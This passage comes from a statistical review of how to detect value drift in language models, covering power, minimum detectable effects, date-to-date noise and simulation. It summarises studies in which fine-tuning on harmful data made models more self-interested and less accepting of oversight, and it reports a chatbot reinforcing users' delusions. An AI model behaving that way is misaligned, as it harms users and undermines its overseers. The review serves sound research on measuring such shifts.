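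The evaluator should also choose the acceptable range before seeing the data, since it is easy to pick one afterwards that the result satisfies. In his earlier study, Kaplan fixed the range in advance at ±0.3 on the seven-point scale. In the drift study, he used his planning threshold of ±5 percentage points as a reference point, but he did not fix the equivalence bounds before taking the measurements.

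### An overall score that missed the shift

Before the main experiments, Kaplan compared the 0% and 100% versions of Qwen on a broader set of tests covering seven dimensions, including honesty and resistance to flattery. The overall aligned rate fell by 2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4. The aligned rate fell much more on two of the dimensions, by about 18 points on self-interest and about 16 on acceptance of oversight, though the second result was borderline.

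The overall score was unlikely to reveal this. If the seven dimensions counted equally and the other five did not change, falls of 18 and 16 points would lower the average by about 5 points. The interval implies that the test could reliably detect only changes of about 7.6 points or more.

Scoring each dimension separately avoids the dilution but makes false alarms more likely. With seven independent tests at the 5% level, an unchanged model would produce at least one about 30% of the time. Dividing the 5% among the seven tests raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 2.69, and each battery then needs about 60% more items for the same power. Kaplan instead used the broad run to choose two dimensions, wrote new items for both, and tested again. On the new items, self-interest fell by 12 points, with an interval from 8 to 17. He had expected the figure to shrink, because chance has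 usually inflated an effect that was picked for being large.

### How far the figures carry

Kaplan worked alone with two models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, and closed or larger models may have different noise. He calculated the precision figures and noise shares after the experiments, so they describe how the batteries performed rather than test predictions. Excluding replies that misunderstood the question removed 24 to 30% of the paired answers for Llama. The large drifts remained after this exclusion, but three marginal results disappeared.

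Most doses had a single training run. A repeat of Llama's 100% dose with a different random seed produced a drift of 25.3 points instead of 30.6. The two results agree within their intervals, but those intervals come from resampling items and reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. They are suitable for a claim about one trained model, but a claim that this kind of data causes drift of a certain size needs several training runs, each counted as one observation.

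The same dose can also have different effects depending on the training data. Training Llama on only risky financial advice moved it 41 points on self-interest compared with training on prudent advice, more than harmful medical advice did at the same dose. The effect can vary even when the examples come from one source. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), one selection of 5% of the harmful data produced a misalignment rate of 20%, and another of the same size produced up to 60%. The finding that a battery detects a 50% dose is therefore specific to the dataset and model tested.

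### Other studies with planted changes

The most sensitive tests look for any change in a model's output. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) reports more than 50% power to detect fine-tuning after 42 training steps. It also detected fine-tuning on code even in the model's continuations of Wikipedia text. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data, whether the examples were benign or harmful. In *You've Changed* (2025), simple features such as word counts revealed a 3 to 5% change in the mixture of text from two models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) introduces a benchmark of 290 altered models, with graded amounts of fine-tuning, deleted weights or added noise, so that researchers can compare methods by the smallest alteration each one detects.

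These methods can establish, using few resources, that a provider has altered a model, but not that its values have changed, because a change in the style or length of its responses would also trigger them.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, came closer to a drift test by scoring a specific behavior. They fine-tuned away the safety training of three open models, saved ten versions of each during the process, and measured how toxic the answers were. Their test processes prompts in batches and can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It is designed to keep the false alarm rate below 5% however often the evaluator checks the results, and the measured rate on unchanged models was also below 5%. With up to 2,000 samples per test, it detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time, and it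 needed fewer samples as the alteration grew.

Several hundred prompts were often enough in that study, but the comparison with 30 hand-written items is rough. Richter and colleagues drew on a large public collection of prompts, so each sample could use a new prompt. Their test also responds to any change in the distribution of toxicity scores, including one that leaves the mean unchanged.

With enough data, even a trivial shift becomes statistically significant. Richter and colleagues handle this with a tolerance. In one experiment, they set it to the difference that changing the sampling settings produced in the same model. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained 17 models on 32 datasets, some of which mixed examples of bad behavior into ordinary training data at 10, 25 or 50%. To measure each type of failure, such as flattery or deception, they asked 200 multiple-choice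 questions 20 times each. If answer noise were the only source of error, this design could detect a shift of about 2 percentage points at a failure rate of 10% on the fixed set of questions. Chen and colleagues therefore count a failure as having emerged only if the increase is statistically significant and exceeds the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model.

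## Repeated tests of models in service

Researchers have repeatedly tested commercial models since 2023. The early studies paid little attention to how much the answers of an unchanged service vary.

### Changed answers and changed averages

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 1,506 multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls. GPT-3.5 answered almost every question both times, but 27% of its answers changed. To see how much of this was chance, the researchers also ran each GPT-3.5 version twice. Answers differed between runs on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. If the two versions had been equivalent, about 5% of the answers would have changed between them, so roughly four fifths of the changes reflect a real difference. Kaplan calls the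 two same-version rates the closest published counterpart to his null test.

Many answers can change without a large shift in the average. On a medical licensing exam in the same study, 12.2% of GPT-4's answers changed, but its accuracy fell by only about 4 points because some changes corrected earlier mistakes. Chen and colleagues did not report whether GPT-3.5's opinions moved in a common direction, although they had enough questions to check. If each answer scored 1 or 0 for some value, the variance of the difference would be at most 0.27 per question, because 27% of answers changed. A test of 1,506 questions could therefore detect an average shift of less than 4 points. Each version's answers were mostly consistent across repeats, partly because the researchers set the temperature to 0.1, so more repeats would have added little.

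GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the opinion questions in March and 22.1% in June, when it often replied that it had no personal opinions. Averages over the answered questions would therefore rest on about 1,470 answers in March and about 333 in June, and the questions that a model still answers are unlikely to be a random sample. Evaluators should report refusals as a separate result and compare opinions only on questions that both versions answered.

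The study also included 100 sensitive requests that a model should decline. GPT-4 answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June, a drop large enough to detect easily with 100 requests. GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2% to 8%, which means that at most ten requests had different outcomes on the two dates. An exact test of that rise gives a p-value between 0.03 and 0.11, depending on how many requests the model answered both times.

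### Large shifts on few items

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports 14 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-5, held through the API in October 2025. Another model played a user drawn to conspiracy theories or showing signs of mania. The paper compares the results with data that a benchmark project, SpiralBench, had collected in August from the same 14 opening messages. Harmful behaviors such as reinforcing delusions outweighed helpful ones such as pushing back by about ten to one in August, but the helpful behaviors predominated in October. GPT-4o scored about the same in both months, which makes it less likely that the simulated user or the grading had changed. ChatGPT-5 had a "chat-latest" name in the API, so OpenAI could change the model without changing the name.

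Kaplan lists this study among earlier work on deployed models, along with Naser (2026), who traced changes in moral values across released versions of 14 models. He notes that none of these studies reports the smallest change it could detect. For the chatbot conversations, this can be estimated from the October results. Human graders gave ChatGPT-5 an average of 1.95 points of harmful behavior per turn, with a standard error of 0.65 across the 14 conversations. If August's results were equally noisy and independent of October's, the minimum detectable effect would be about 2.7 points. The study could detect a reversal, but it would have missed a doubling of harmful behavior about half the time.

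Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, shows that a large shift can be detected with few items. Guo had twenty models review papers submitted to a machine learning conference and counted how many papers each model rated on the "accept" side of the scale. From Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5, the accept share fell by 68 percentage points on 22 papers, with an interval from 50 to 86. Fifteen papers moved off the accept side and none moved onto it. From Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the share fell by 71 points on 24 papers, with 17 moving off the accept side and none onto it. When Guo reran each of these four models as a null test, between one and five papers changed sides.

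A sign test calculates how likely it is that chance alone would move so many papers in the same direction. If no paper moves up, six moving down are significant at the 5% level, since 2 × (1/2)⁶ is 0.03. If 68% of papers move down and none move up, a sample of ten has an 81% chance of including at least six that move down. Larger samples confirmed the direction but showed somewhat smaller falls. In a preregistered test, the accept share fell by 52 points on 183 randomly drawn papers for Opus and by 53 points on 60 for Gemini.

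With 24 papers, a change smaller than six papers (25 percentage points) cannot reach significance. Guo compared eleven pairs of consecutive model generations. Six pairs showed falls of 25 to 71 points with no paper moving up, and the other five changed by no more than 12 points. Those five results are compatible with stability or with a shift large enough to matter to anyone using the scores to select papers.

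The size of the drop also depended on the instructions. It grew to 79 points for Opus when the prompt stated that about 30% of submissions are accepted, and shrank to 43 when Guo replaced the client's system prompt with a single line. The drop appeared under every set of instructions, but an evaluator who wants to report its size needs to test more than one. The sign test works the same way for value questions as for these judgments of scientific papers, but the figures don't show how large shifts on value questions usually are.

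### A month of daily readings

Most repeated tests compare two dates, but *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) covers 30 consecutive days, from September 13 to October 12, 2026. Twice a day, in a fresh chat each time, five chatbot configurations from three providers scored the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents on a scale from −5 to +5, along with 15 hypothetical reforms.

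For Gemini and three Claude configurations, two scores for the same action on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points on average. After 25 days, the difference was 0.46 to 0.62. Much of the increase appeared overnight: scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day. Vasilyev attributes this mainly to the order of the items, which changed every day but was the same for both runs on a given day. The design can't fully separate the effect of item order from other changes between days. An evaluator can avoid this problem by keeping one order throughout or by drawing a new order for every run.

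These figures are average absolute differences for single items, so they don't show how far the average over the battery moved. If some items rise and others fall, the changes cancel. The daily averages revealed something else, namely three changes in the services themselves:

- **Mistral:** On September 27, the provider moved the account to a new version of its chat product. The average size of the action scores, ignoring their sign, fell from 3.20 to 2.50 and stayed lower for the rest of the month. The only visible signs were a renamed option and, a day later, a missing one.
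- **Claude Sonnet 5:** On six days, the model gave a later date for the end of its training data than usual. On those days it also wrote longer comments and rated the reforms lower, but its scores for presidential actions hardly changed.
- **Claude Opus 5:** On five days between September 15 and 21, the scores moved toward zero, with an average size of about 2.0 instead of 2.8. The episode ended on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Its cause is unknown.

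The Opus episode could have misled an evaluator who tested on only two dates. Within one day, chance moves the average of 40 scores by roughly 0.1 points. Tests on September 15 and September 29 would have differed by about eight standard errors, and the evaluator would have reported a lasting change in the model's judgments when its scores had only returned to their usual level.

The episode would not have shown up in the average signed score. Across all five configurations, the models scored the actions of the Obama and Biden administrations positively and those of the two Trump administrations negatively, and the scores for all 40 actions averaged less than 0.1. Moving every score a quarter of the way toward zero would barely change that average. When a battery has items on both sides of zero, the evaluator should also track the average absolute score, or reverse the sign of the items on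 one side.

Vasilyev tested these changes on daily averages, shuffling the 30 days instead of the thousands of individual scores. This is appropriate when a whole day's answers can shift together, but it still assumes that neighboring days are independent. Unusual days came in clusters for both Opus and Sonnet, so the true p-values are probably somewhat larger than reported. The evidence for Mistral is still strong, because on five of the eight measures the ranges of daily averages before and after the switch did not overlap.

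### Why dates differ

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, distinguishes two ways a hosted model can change while its name stays the same. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model but changes how it runs, for example by adding a safety filter. In product drift, the provider points the name at another model or retires it. Facchini asked models to make investment decisions about startups whose founders differed only in name and university, using 248,400 calls on three occasions over 13 months. All the models favored founders from elite universities. Only one model was still available under its 2025 name a year later, and its preference was about four fifths of its original size.

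The evaluator's own choices add to the variation. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, GPT-4o averaged 12.7 points of harmful behavior per turn through the API and 7.4 in the ChatGPT interface, so a team that switched from the API to the interface between tests would find a large false improvement. Huang counts the model version, the exact form of the request and the serving date as part of what an evaluator measures. The supplement to that study includes a case in which a model's behavior changed but its name did not, and examines what command-line programs add to an evaluator's requests. A provider could also change a default, such as how much a model reasons before it answers.

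Servers contribute as well, although answer noise must account for some of the three-point spread that Kaplan found between server instances.

### How many dates a test needs

Let η² be the date variance, meaning how much an unchanged version's average score varies from date to date for reasons that affect the whole battery. If the evaluator tests on D dates before a suspected change and D dates after it, with K repeats per wording on each date, the variance of the measured shift is:

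variance = [ω² + γ²/V + 2σ²/(VKD)] / n + 2η²/D

As with shared templates, adding items can't reduce the last term. Suppose readings vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 1 point. With one day of testing before and one after, the standard error can't fall below √2, or about 1.41 points, so the minimum detectable effect can't fall below 2.8 × 1.41, or about 4 points.

Two single days also give no estimate of η, so the evaluator must know it from earlier monitoring or estimate it from the test dates. Estimating it from only a few dates raises the threshold for significance, as it does with few items. The table gives the smallest shift that each number of dates can detect when η is 1 point, ignoring all other noise:

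| Dates before and after | η known from earlier monitoring | η estimated from these dates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 4.0 points | not possible |
| 2 and 2 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| 3 and 3 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 5 and 5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 8 and 8 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

All the entries are proportional to η, the day-to-day variation, so they double if η is 2 points instead of 1. Three dates on each side are a sensible minimum, and with five an evaluator can detect a shift of about 2η. Detecting a shift no larger than η would take about 16 dates on each side, even if η were known.

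A test can cover more dates without using more model calls. Ten repeats on one day and two repeats on each of five days use the same number of calls and reduce answer noise equally, but the second plan also cuts the date variance by a factor of five.

Test dates should be far enough apart to provide separate evidence. If results from five consecutive days all have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, they give only as much information as 1.7 independent days. The Opus and Sonnet episodes each fell within about a week, so five dates spread over a month are much safer than five consecutive days. Continuing to test after a shift appears also helps distinguish a passing episode, like the one with Opus, from a lasting change, like the one with Mistral.

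To estimate η, the evaluator runs the battery on several dates with no known change, takes the variance of the daily averages, subtracts the part due to answer noise, and takes the square root. If the daily averages have a standard deviation of 1.2 points and answer noise alone would produce 0.7, then η is √(1.2² − 0.7²), or about 1 point.

Repeated testing has to begin before the model changes. If the evaluator tested the earlier version on only one date, the floor stays at 2.8 × η no matter how many dates they test the later version on. Facchini found that providers promise between zero and six months' notice before they change or retire a model. Only one of the four models in that study's first round was still available by the same route a year later. A team that waits for an announcement may have no time to collect a baseline.

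When both versions are still available, the evaluator can test them on the same dates, so that any disturbance affecting both cancels out. Guo ran all twenty models within eight days, so months of changes in the services could not be mistaken for differences between versions. Testing on the same dates does not remove a disturbance that affects only one model. In Vasilyev's data, the two Opus configurations moved together almost perfectly from day to day, but the Mistral change affected only Mistral.

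### Power computed after the result

Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, claims that GPT-4o changed between May and June 2026. An AI agent tried different ways of answering, GPT-4o judged which answers were better, and the agent shifted toward the winning styles. Liu measured how strongly preferences learned on text tasks carried over to tasks about images. This "coupling" averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. When reviewers objected to the small sample, Liu replied that the observed effect was so large that eight runs per date gave more than 99.9% power.

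That figure is called observed power. It is the answer to the question of how often the test would succeed if the true effect were exactly as large as the measured one. For a given test, it depends only on the p-value:

| Two-sided p-value | Observed power |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 25% |
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 73% |
| 0.001 | 91% |

Observed power is calculated by assuming that the measured effect is the true one, so it can't resolve a concern about sample size. It is always at least 50% for a significant result and near 100% when the p-value is tiny, so citing it in support of a significant result only restates the p-value. Useful power calculations start from a shift chosen for its practical importance. Given the scatter among Liu's runs, eight runs per batch could detect a difference in coupling of about 0.4 with 80% power.

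Even that calculation covers only the variation between runs within a batch. Eight runs in one batch share one set of conditions, so Liu had only one reading from May and one from June to support a claim about change over time. On June 27, Liu called the same dated version of GPT-4o through a different intermediary. Five runs with the original procedure averaged 1.25, close to the May result, and none was zero. The three batches, treated as three readings, have a standard deviation of about 0.7, which makes the gap between May and June only 1.2 standard errors.

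Liu describes a silent update as "the only plausible explanation" for the June zeros, but the later runs make a fault in the first intermediary or in the experiment's software at least as likely. The zeros also suggest a fault, because coupling is exactly zero only if two separately trained sets of preferences end up identical. This is unlikely under random sampling but would happen if the judge's verdicts never reached the agent. Liu also excludes another GPT-4o result in which two measures came out as zero, calling it a data artifact. Running the same version through both intermediaries on several days in June would have helped to distinguish a change in the model from a broken connection, whereas adding runs to the original batch would not.

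## Re-examinations of published comparisons

Liu's runs are a single case, but other researchers have re-examined whole sets of published comparisons to see how many had enough data to detect the differences at issue. None of the re-examinations below covers comparisons of values between two versions of a model, so the failure rates they report are not estimates for drift studies. But drift studies have the same sources of error, and the same arithmetic applies to them.

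### Language benchmarks in 2020

In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) raised the problem of low statistical power in research on language processing. They estimate power by simulation. The researcher assumes a true difference between two systems, generates thousands of artificial datasets under that assumption, and runs the planned significance test on each. Power is the share of datasets that give a significant result in the right direction.

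When two models answer the same questions, the simulation needs two inputs: the gap in accuracy, and how often the models are both right or both wrong. Agreement matters because McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no scores, uses only the questions on which the models disagree. Card and colleagues estimated both inputs from past results. They collected 119 accuracy comparisons from 14 papers that used GLUE, a popular set of language-understanding tests, and measured agreement among ten strong models. They then compared the smallest gain over the best model of the day that each test could detect with the average gain that papers had claimed:

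| GLUE test | Questions | Detectable gain, in points | Average claimed gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC (whether two sentences are paraphrases) | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QQP (whether two questions are duplicates) | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

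On the three smallest tests, the typical claimed gain was well below what the test could reliably detect.

Most of the papers had not reported a significance test, so Card and colleagues predicted what one would have shown. They estimated that only 46% of the reported improvements would have had adequate power and about 51% would have been significant. To estimate power, they predicted each comparison's gain from all the other comparisons, which avoids the circularity of observed power. However, the predictions still rely on published gains, which are too large if researchers mostly published the comparisons that turned out well. In that case, the true share with adequate power was below 46%.

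Studies that rely on human ratings did worse. Card and colleagues examined 117 comparisons from 41 papers at a 2019 conference. In 69% of them, people had rated 100 items or fewer, and the most common number of raters was three. Simulations based on several large rating datasets showed that three raters and 100 items are too few to detect a difference smaller than about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with the least noisy data, detecting a difference of 0.05 took at least ten ratings per item.

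A difference of 0.05 on that scale is a five-point shift on a value battery. Studies commonly have three judges score 100 answers from each version. Automated judges may be more consistent than paid workers, so the thresholds could be lower. But the simulations also allowed for raters who favor one system more than other raters do, and automated judges can differ this way too.

### Close rankings on leaderboards

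The 40 model pairs that Kotawala used to compare sample-size formulas come from the Open LLM Leaderboard v1, a public ranking of open models. Five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters took four tests, which gives ten pairs per test. Kotawala calls a gap "resolved" if the test has at least as many questions as it would need to detect a gap of that size with 80% power. This is stricter than statistical significance, because the measured gap must be at least 2.8 standard errors from zero, not 1.96. Eleven of the 40 pairs failed:

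| Gap between the two models | Pairs | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 points | 7 | 7 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 |
| More than 5 points | 23 | 0 |

One of the eleven comparisons shows the difference between the two standards. Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B were 0.46 points apart on HellaSwag, a test with 10,042 questions. One version of McNemar's test gives p = 0.049 and another gives 0.054, so whether the gap is significant at the 5% level depends on the version used. By Kotawala's standard, HellaSwag has only about half the questions needed to detect a gap of this size. The same is true of any result right at the 5% level, since (1.96/2.8)² is 0.49.

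This ratio is useful for showing which sizes of gap a benchmark can support, but Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair it contains no more information than the p-value. The ratio also doesn't show that the two models are equal or that the ranking is wrong. Drifts of four or five points, which most examples in this report aim to detect, fall in the range where some comparisons failed, even though the leaderboard's tests are much longer than a typical value battery.

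Kotawala compared adjacent pairs among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a harder knowledge test with 12,032 questions. Four of the nine pairs were unresolved when questions were treated as independent, and six were unresolved after clustering by subject. The fourth and fifth models were 6.6 points apart, a gap that would take only 432 questions to detect if questions were independent. But much of that gap came from particular subjects. The correlation between questions in the same subject was only 0.036, but with about 859 questions per subject, it produced a design effect of 31.5 and raised the requirement to 13,621 questions.

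An update that changes a model's advice on only some topics would have the same effect on a drift test. The estimate is uncertain because there are only 14 subjects. Other ways of grouping the questions left five to nine pairs unresolved, while random groups left the original four.

The sample-size shortcut described earlier would hide some of these failures, because it gave a median of half the questions needed across the 40 real pairs. The error is harmless when two models are far apart, because the test is long enough by either formula. Kotawala shows that common tools make the mistake easy, but does not claim that published studies have made it.

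### Intervals that count only reruns

Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests AI agents on 89 command-line tasks. Its leaderboard shows a confidence interval for each model, based on how much the model's results vary across repeated runs of the same tasks. Those intervals clearly separate 4 of the 16 neighboring pairs among 17 ranked models.

Messing reanalyzed 22,198 trials run under six harnesses, the programs that give a model its instructions and tools and let it act step by step. He accounted for two sources of noise that the published intervals leave out: the choice of tasks, and the way some models do better in one harness than in another. With these included, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

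Messing estimated that the match between model and harness moves a model's score by a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If two models respond to harnesses independently, this variation alone gives a comparison in a single harness a standard error of at least √2 × 3.5, or about 5 points. The comparison can then reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more, however many tasks the models complete. Two versions of one model probably respond more alike, which would make smaller differences detectable.

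The published intervals suit a reader who will use the same harness and wants to know about these 89 tasks, just as repeated runs alone are enough to show drift on a fixed battery. Messing recommends treating the intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty. Intervals that reflect only repeated runs are common. He lists several other benchmarks that report them, and quotes OpenAI's own warning that its method "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". Evaluators who report drift with such intervals should say that the intervals hold only for the items tested.

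### Five repeats of one question

Some researchers ask a model the same question a few times under two conditions and compare the answers. In the corrected version of his study of brand recommendations (September 2026), Żatuchin calculated how often this method detects a real difference. He measured effects with Cliff's δ, the probability that a random answer from one condition scores higher than a random answer from the other, minus the probability of the reverse. By convention, a δ of 0.474 counts as large.

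With five answers per condition, a rank-based test detected an effect of that size only 15 to 19% of the time. Several published studies, including three by Żatuchin's own group, used five. For the same effect, 80% power required 15 to 25 answers per condition, and a medium effect required 30 or more. With three answers per condition, the test can never be significant at the 5% level. There are 20 ways to divide six answers into two groups of three, so even if every answer from one version outscores every answer from the other, the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 10%.

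These figures come from simulated data, but Żatuchin also checked them on political questions. Another research team had put the 62 questions of the Political Compass to ChatGPT 100 times under each of five personas, and he repeatedly drew small samples from those answers. For large effects, the median power was 43% with five answers and reached 80% with ten. Power was higher than in the simulation partly because the large effects included every effect above 0.474, not only those at that threshold.

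Five repeats are a problem only when the claim concerns one question. In another of Żatuchin's simulations, which pooled eight questions and three models, five repeats gave 97% power for a medium effect and 64% for a small one. He calls these figures an upper bound, and a shift that varied between questions would be harder to detect. Bhatia and colleagues also collected five answers per question, but they averaged over 50 questions on each topic, so their data support claims about a model's stance on immigration much better than claims about its answer to any one question.

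### From 0.4% to 0.9%

Some value-drift studies are also difficult because the behavior they look for is rare. "Emergent misalignment" is the tendency of a model trained on narrowly harmful data to behave badly on unrelated questions. Kaplan points out that its published rates for open models are often below 1%, and asks what it would take to tell a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%.

For independent yes-or-no replies, the variance of each model's replies is p(1 − p), and the sample-size formula gives:

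n = 7.85 × (0.004 × 0.996 + 0.009 × 0.991) / 0.005²

The two products add up to 0.0129, and 0.005² is 0.000025, so n is about 4,050 replies from each model. Samples that large would still include only about 16 misaligned replies from one model and 36 from the other. If the design effect were three, the largest in Kaplan's data, each model would need about 12,000 replies.

The number of questions also limits how much an evaluation can show. Kaplan criticizes a well-known eight-question evaluation by Betley and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code made it misaligned on unrelated topics. An evaluator could collect 500 replies to each question, or 4,000 in total, but would still have only eight independent observations for a claim about the model's behavior in general. If the shifts in two replies to the same question had a correlation of just 0.01, replies to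 eight questions could never provide more information than 800 independent replies.

A simple case shows why more replies don't help. Suppose the evaluator has removed all answer noise, and the entire change comes from one of the eight questions. The average shift then equals one standard error, whether the misalignment rate on that question rose by 4 points or by 40. In a t-test with eight questions, the average shift must be at least 2.36 standard errors to be significant. If some questions move by the same amount and the rest don't move, at least four must move to reach that threshold.

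### When small evaluations are enough

Kaplan accepts that readings from a few questions can be informative when researchers pool them across many models. He cites Dickson, who fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code and found misaligned replies 0.68% of the time, compared with 0.07% without the fine-tuning. Pooling makes each model an observation. If the rate rose in all nine models, for example, a sign test would give p = 2 × (1/2)⁹, or 0.004. That would be good evidence that this kind of training tends to cause misalignment on the questions asked. It would not establish which of the nine models had changed, and someone monitoring a single model needs to know whether that model has changed.

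A small evaluation is also more useful when the effect is large. Telling 0.4% from 5% takes only about 190 independent replies per model. Eight questions can support a general claim if the change is large and broad. In Kaplan's experiments with planted drift, the standard deviation of the shift across items was about two thirds of the mean shift. At that ratio, and with answer noise averaged out, the mean shift over eight questions would be about 4.2 standard errors from zero, and a t-test would detect it roughly 95% of the time.

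Eight questions therefore work reasonably well for discovering a dramatic change, but poorly for measuring a small one, comparing two similar training sets, or showing that a model has stayed the same.

### What low power does to published findings

A test with low power often misses real drift, and the results that do reach significance can exaggerate the true effect or have the wrong direction. Card and colleagues, following Gelman and Carlin, call these Type M (magnitude) and Type S (sign) errors.

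Exaggeration follows from the significance threshold. The invented test of financial caution, with 100 answers per version, has a standard error of 5.3 points, so only a measured change of at least 1.96 × 5.3, or 10.4 points, counts as significant. If the true fall is four points, every significant result must overstate it by a factor of at least 2.6. The bell curve gives the average among the significant results:

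| True fall, in points | Power | Average size of a significant change, in points | Exaggeration | Share of significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 13 | 6.3 times | 15% |
| 4 | 12% | 13 | 3.2 times | 3% |
| 10 | 47% | 14 | 1.4 times | under 0.1% |
| 15 | 81% | 17 | 1.1 times | under 0.1% |

Significant results average between 13 and 17 points whether the true fall is 2 points or 15, so their size depends more on the test than on the model. When the true fall is 2 points, about one significant result in seven would show the model becoming more cautious.

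If researchers publish only significant results, readers see only these exaggerated figures. If the true shift were four points, an evaluator who planned a follow-up around a published 13-point shift would collect about a tenth of the data needed. Card and colleagues looked for signs of selective publication in their sample of human ratings. Smaller studies did report slightly larger differences, but the pattern could easily have been due to chance.

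The same thing can happen within one study if the evaluator tests several values and then reports the one that changed most. This selection may explain why Kaplan's estimate for self-interest shrank from 18 points to 12 on new questions.

Low power also raises the proportion of false alarms among published findings. Suppose evaluators test 100 updates, half of which lower caution by four points while the rest change nothing. At 12% power, they would detect about six of the real shifts and raise two or three false alarms, so about 30% of the significant results would be false. At 80% power, about 6% would be false.

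A small study can report "no change" even when it had little chance of detecting one. Suppose an evaluator collects 400 independent replies from an updated model and none is misaligned. The upper 95% confidence bound on the true rate is about 3/400, or 0.75%, so the rate could have risen from 0.1% to 0.7% without producing any misaligned replies. Unless the study states its minimum detectable effect or an equivalence bound, readers can't tell whether the model held steady or the test was too small to detect a change.

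## Simulation and a worked plan for a study

The sample-size formula quickly shows whether a planned test is too small, but it assumes averages follow a bell curve and all groups of answers are the same size. Simulation, which Card and colleagues used to re-examine the GLUE comparisons, needs neither assumption.

### Power by simulation

Adapted to a drift test with n items, V wordings and K repeats, their algorithm has six steps:

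1. Choose the drift to detect, the earlier version's chance of a cautious answer on each item, and values for ω² and γ², the variances of the true shift between items and between wordings.
2. For each item, draw a true shift at random around the chosen drift, with variance ω². For each of its wordings, add a further random shift with variance γ².
3. Each wording now has a chance of a cautious answer from each version. Use those chances to draw K yes-or-no answers per version.
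4. Run the planned test on these answers and record whether the result is significant and in which direction.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times. Power is the share of runs with a significant result in the right direction.
6. Set the drift to zero and run everything again. The share of significant results is now the false alarm rate, which should be close to 5%.

The evaluator then changes n, V or K until the power reaches 80%.

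A probability can't go above 100% or below 0%, so a model that is cautious 95% of the time on some item can't become 10 points more cautious. The usual solution is to draw the shifts in log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit, and then adjust them until the average change in probability equals the chosen drift.

For a design with 80% power, the standard error of the simulated power estimate is 1.3 percentage points after 1,000 runs and 0.4 after 10,000. Żatuchin used 200 runs for each setting in his pooled simulations, which gives a standard error of 2.8 points at the same power. 200 runs are enough to rule out a design with far too little power, but too few to choose between two designs with similar power.

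The hardest part is choosing realistic values in step 1, so Card and colleagues recommend computing power for a range of values. They suggest taking these from validation data or past results, and using moderate assumptions only when neither is available.

Software can do much of this work. *How Many Samples Do We Need?* (Basile, Sarvazyan and González, 2026) introduced sk-power, an open-source Python library that simulates evaluations, estimates minimum detectable effects and assesses the reliability of reported gains. Its interface follows scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library. *NLPStatTest* (Zhu, Mak and colleagues, 2020) presented an older toolkit that calculates the sample size for a paired t-test from the expected mean and standard deviation of the differences. Whatever the tool, the simulated data must have the same structure as the real data, with wordings grouped under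 their items.

### When the formula is wrong

The formula can be badly wrong when scores are close to 0 or 1. Suppose the earlier version refuses all 35 harmful requests, and an update gives it a 10% chance of complying with each. With one answer per request, the variance of each difference is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. The standard error is 5.1 points, and the formula gives about 50% power. But a sign test needs at least six changed requests to reach significance, and the binomial probability of that many is only 13%.

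An ordinary t-test on the same data would detect the change 47% of the time, because it gives a significant result with as few as four changed requests. If changes in either direction were equally likely, four changes would all go the same way one time in eight, so four changes in the same direction are weak evidence of drift. An evaluator can find this kind of difference between tests by simulating the planned test both with and without drift.

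The bell curve is also a poor approximation for small batteries. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the bell curve for large samples.) Even with 100 independent questions, the standard 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also did poorly. When questions came in clusters, clustered standard errors did not fix the problem in small samples. In paired comparisons, intervals from every non-Bayesian method they tried contained the true difference much less often than they should have.

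The failure is clearest when a model answers every question the same way. If it gives 20 cautious answers out of 20, the estimated standard error is zero, so the standard interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, a better method for proportions, runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval for a single score, and Bayesian intervals for comparisons. Their main simulations drew the true accuracies from the distribution that the Bayesian methods assume, which somewhat favors those methods. With other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the standard ones.

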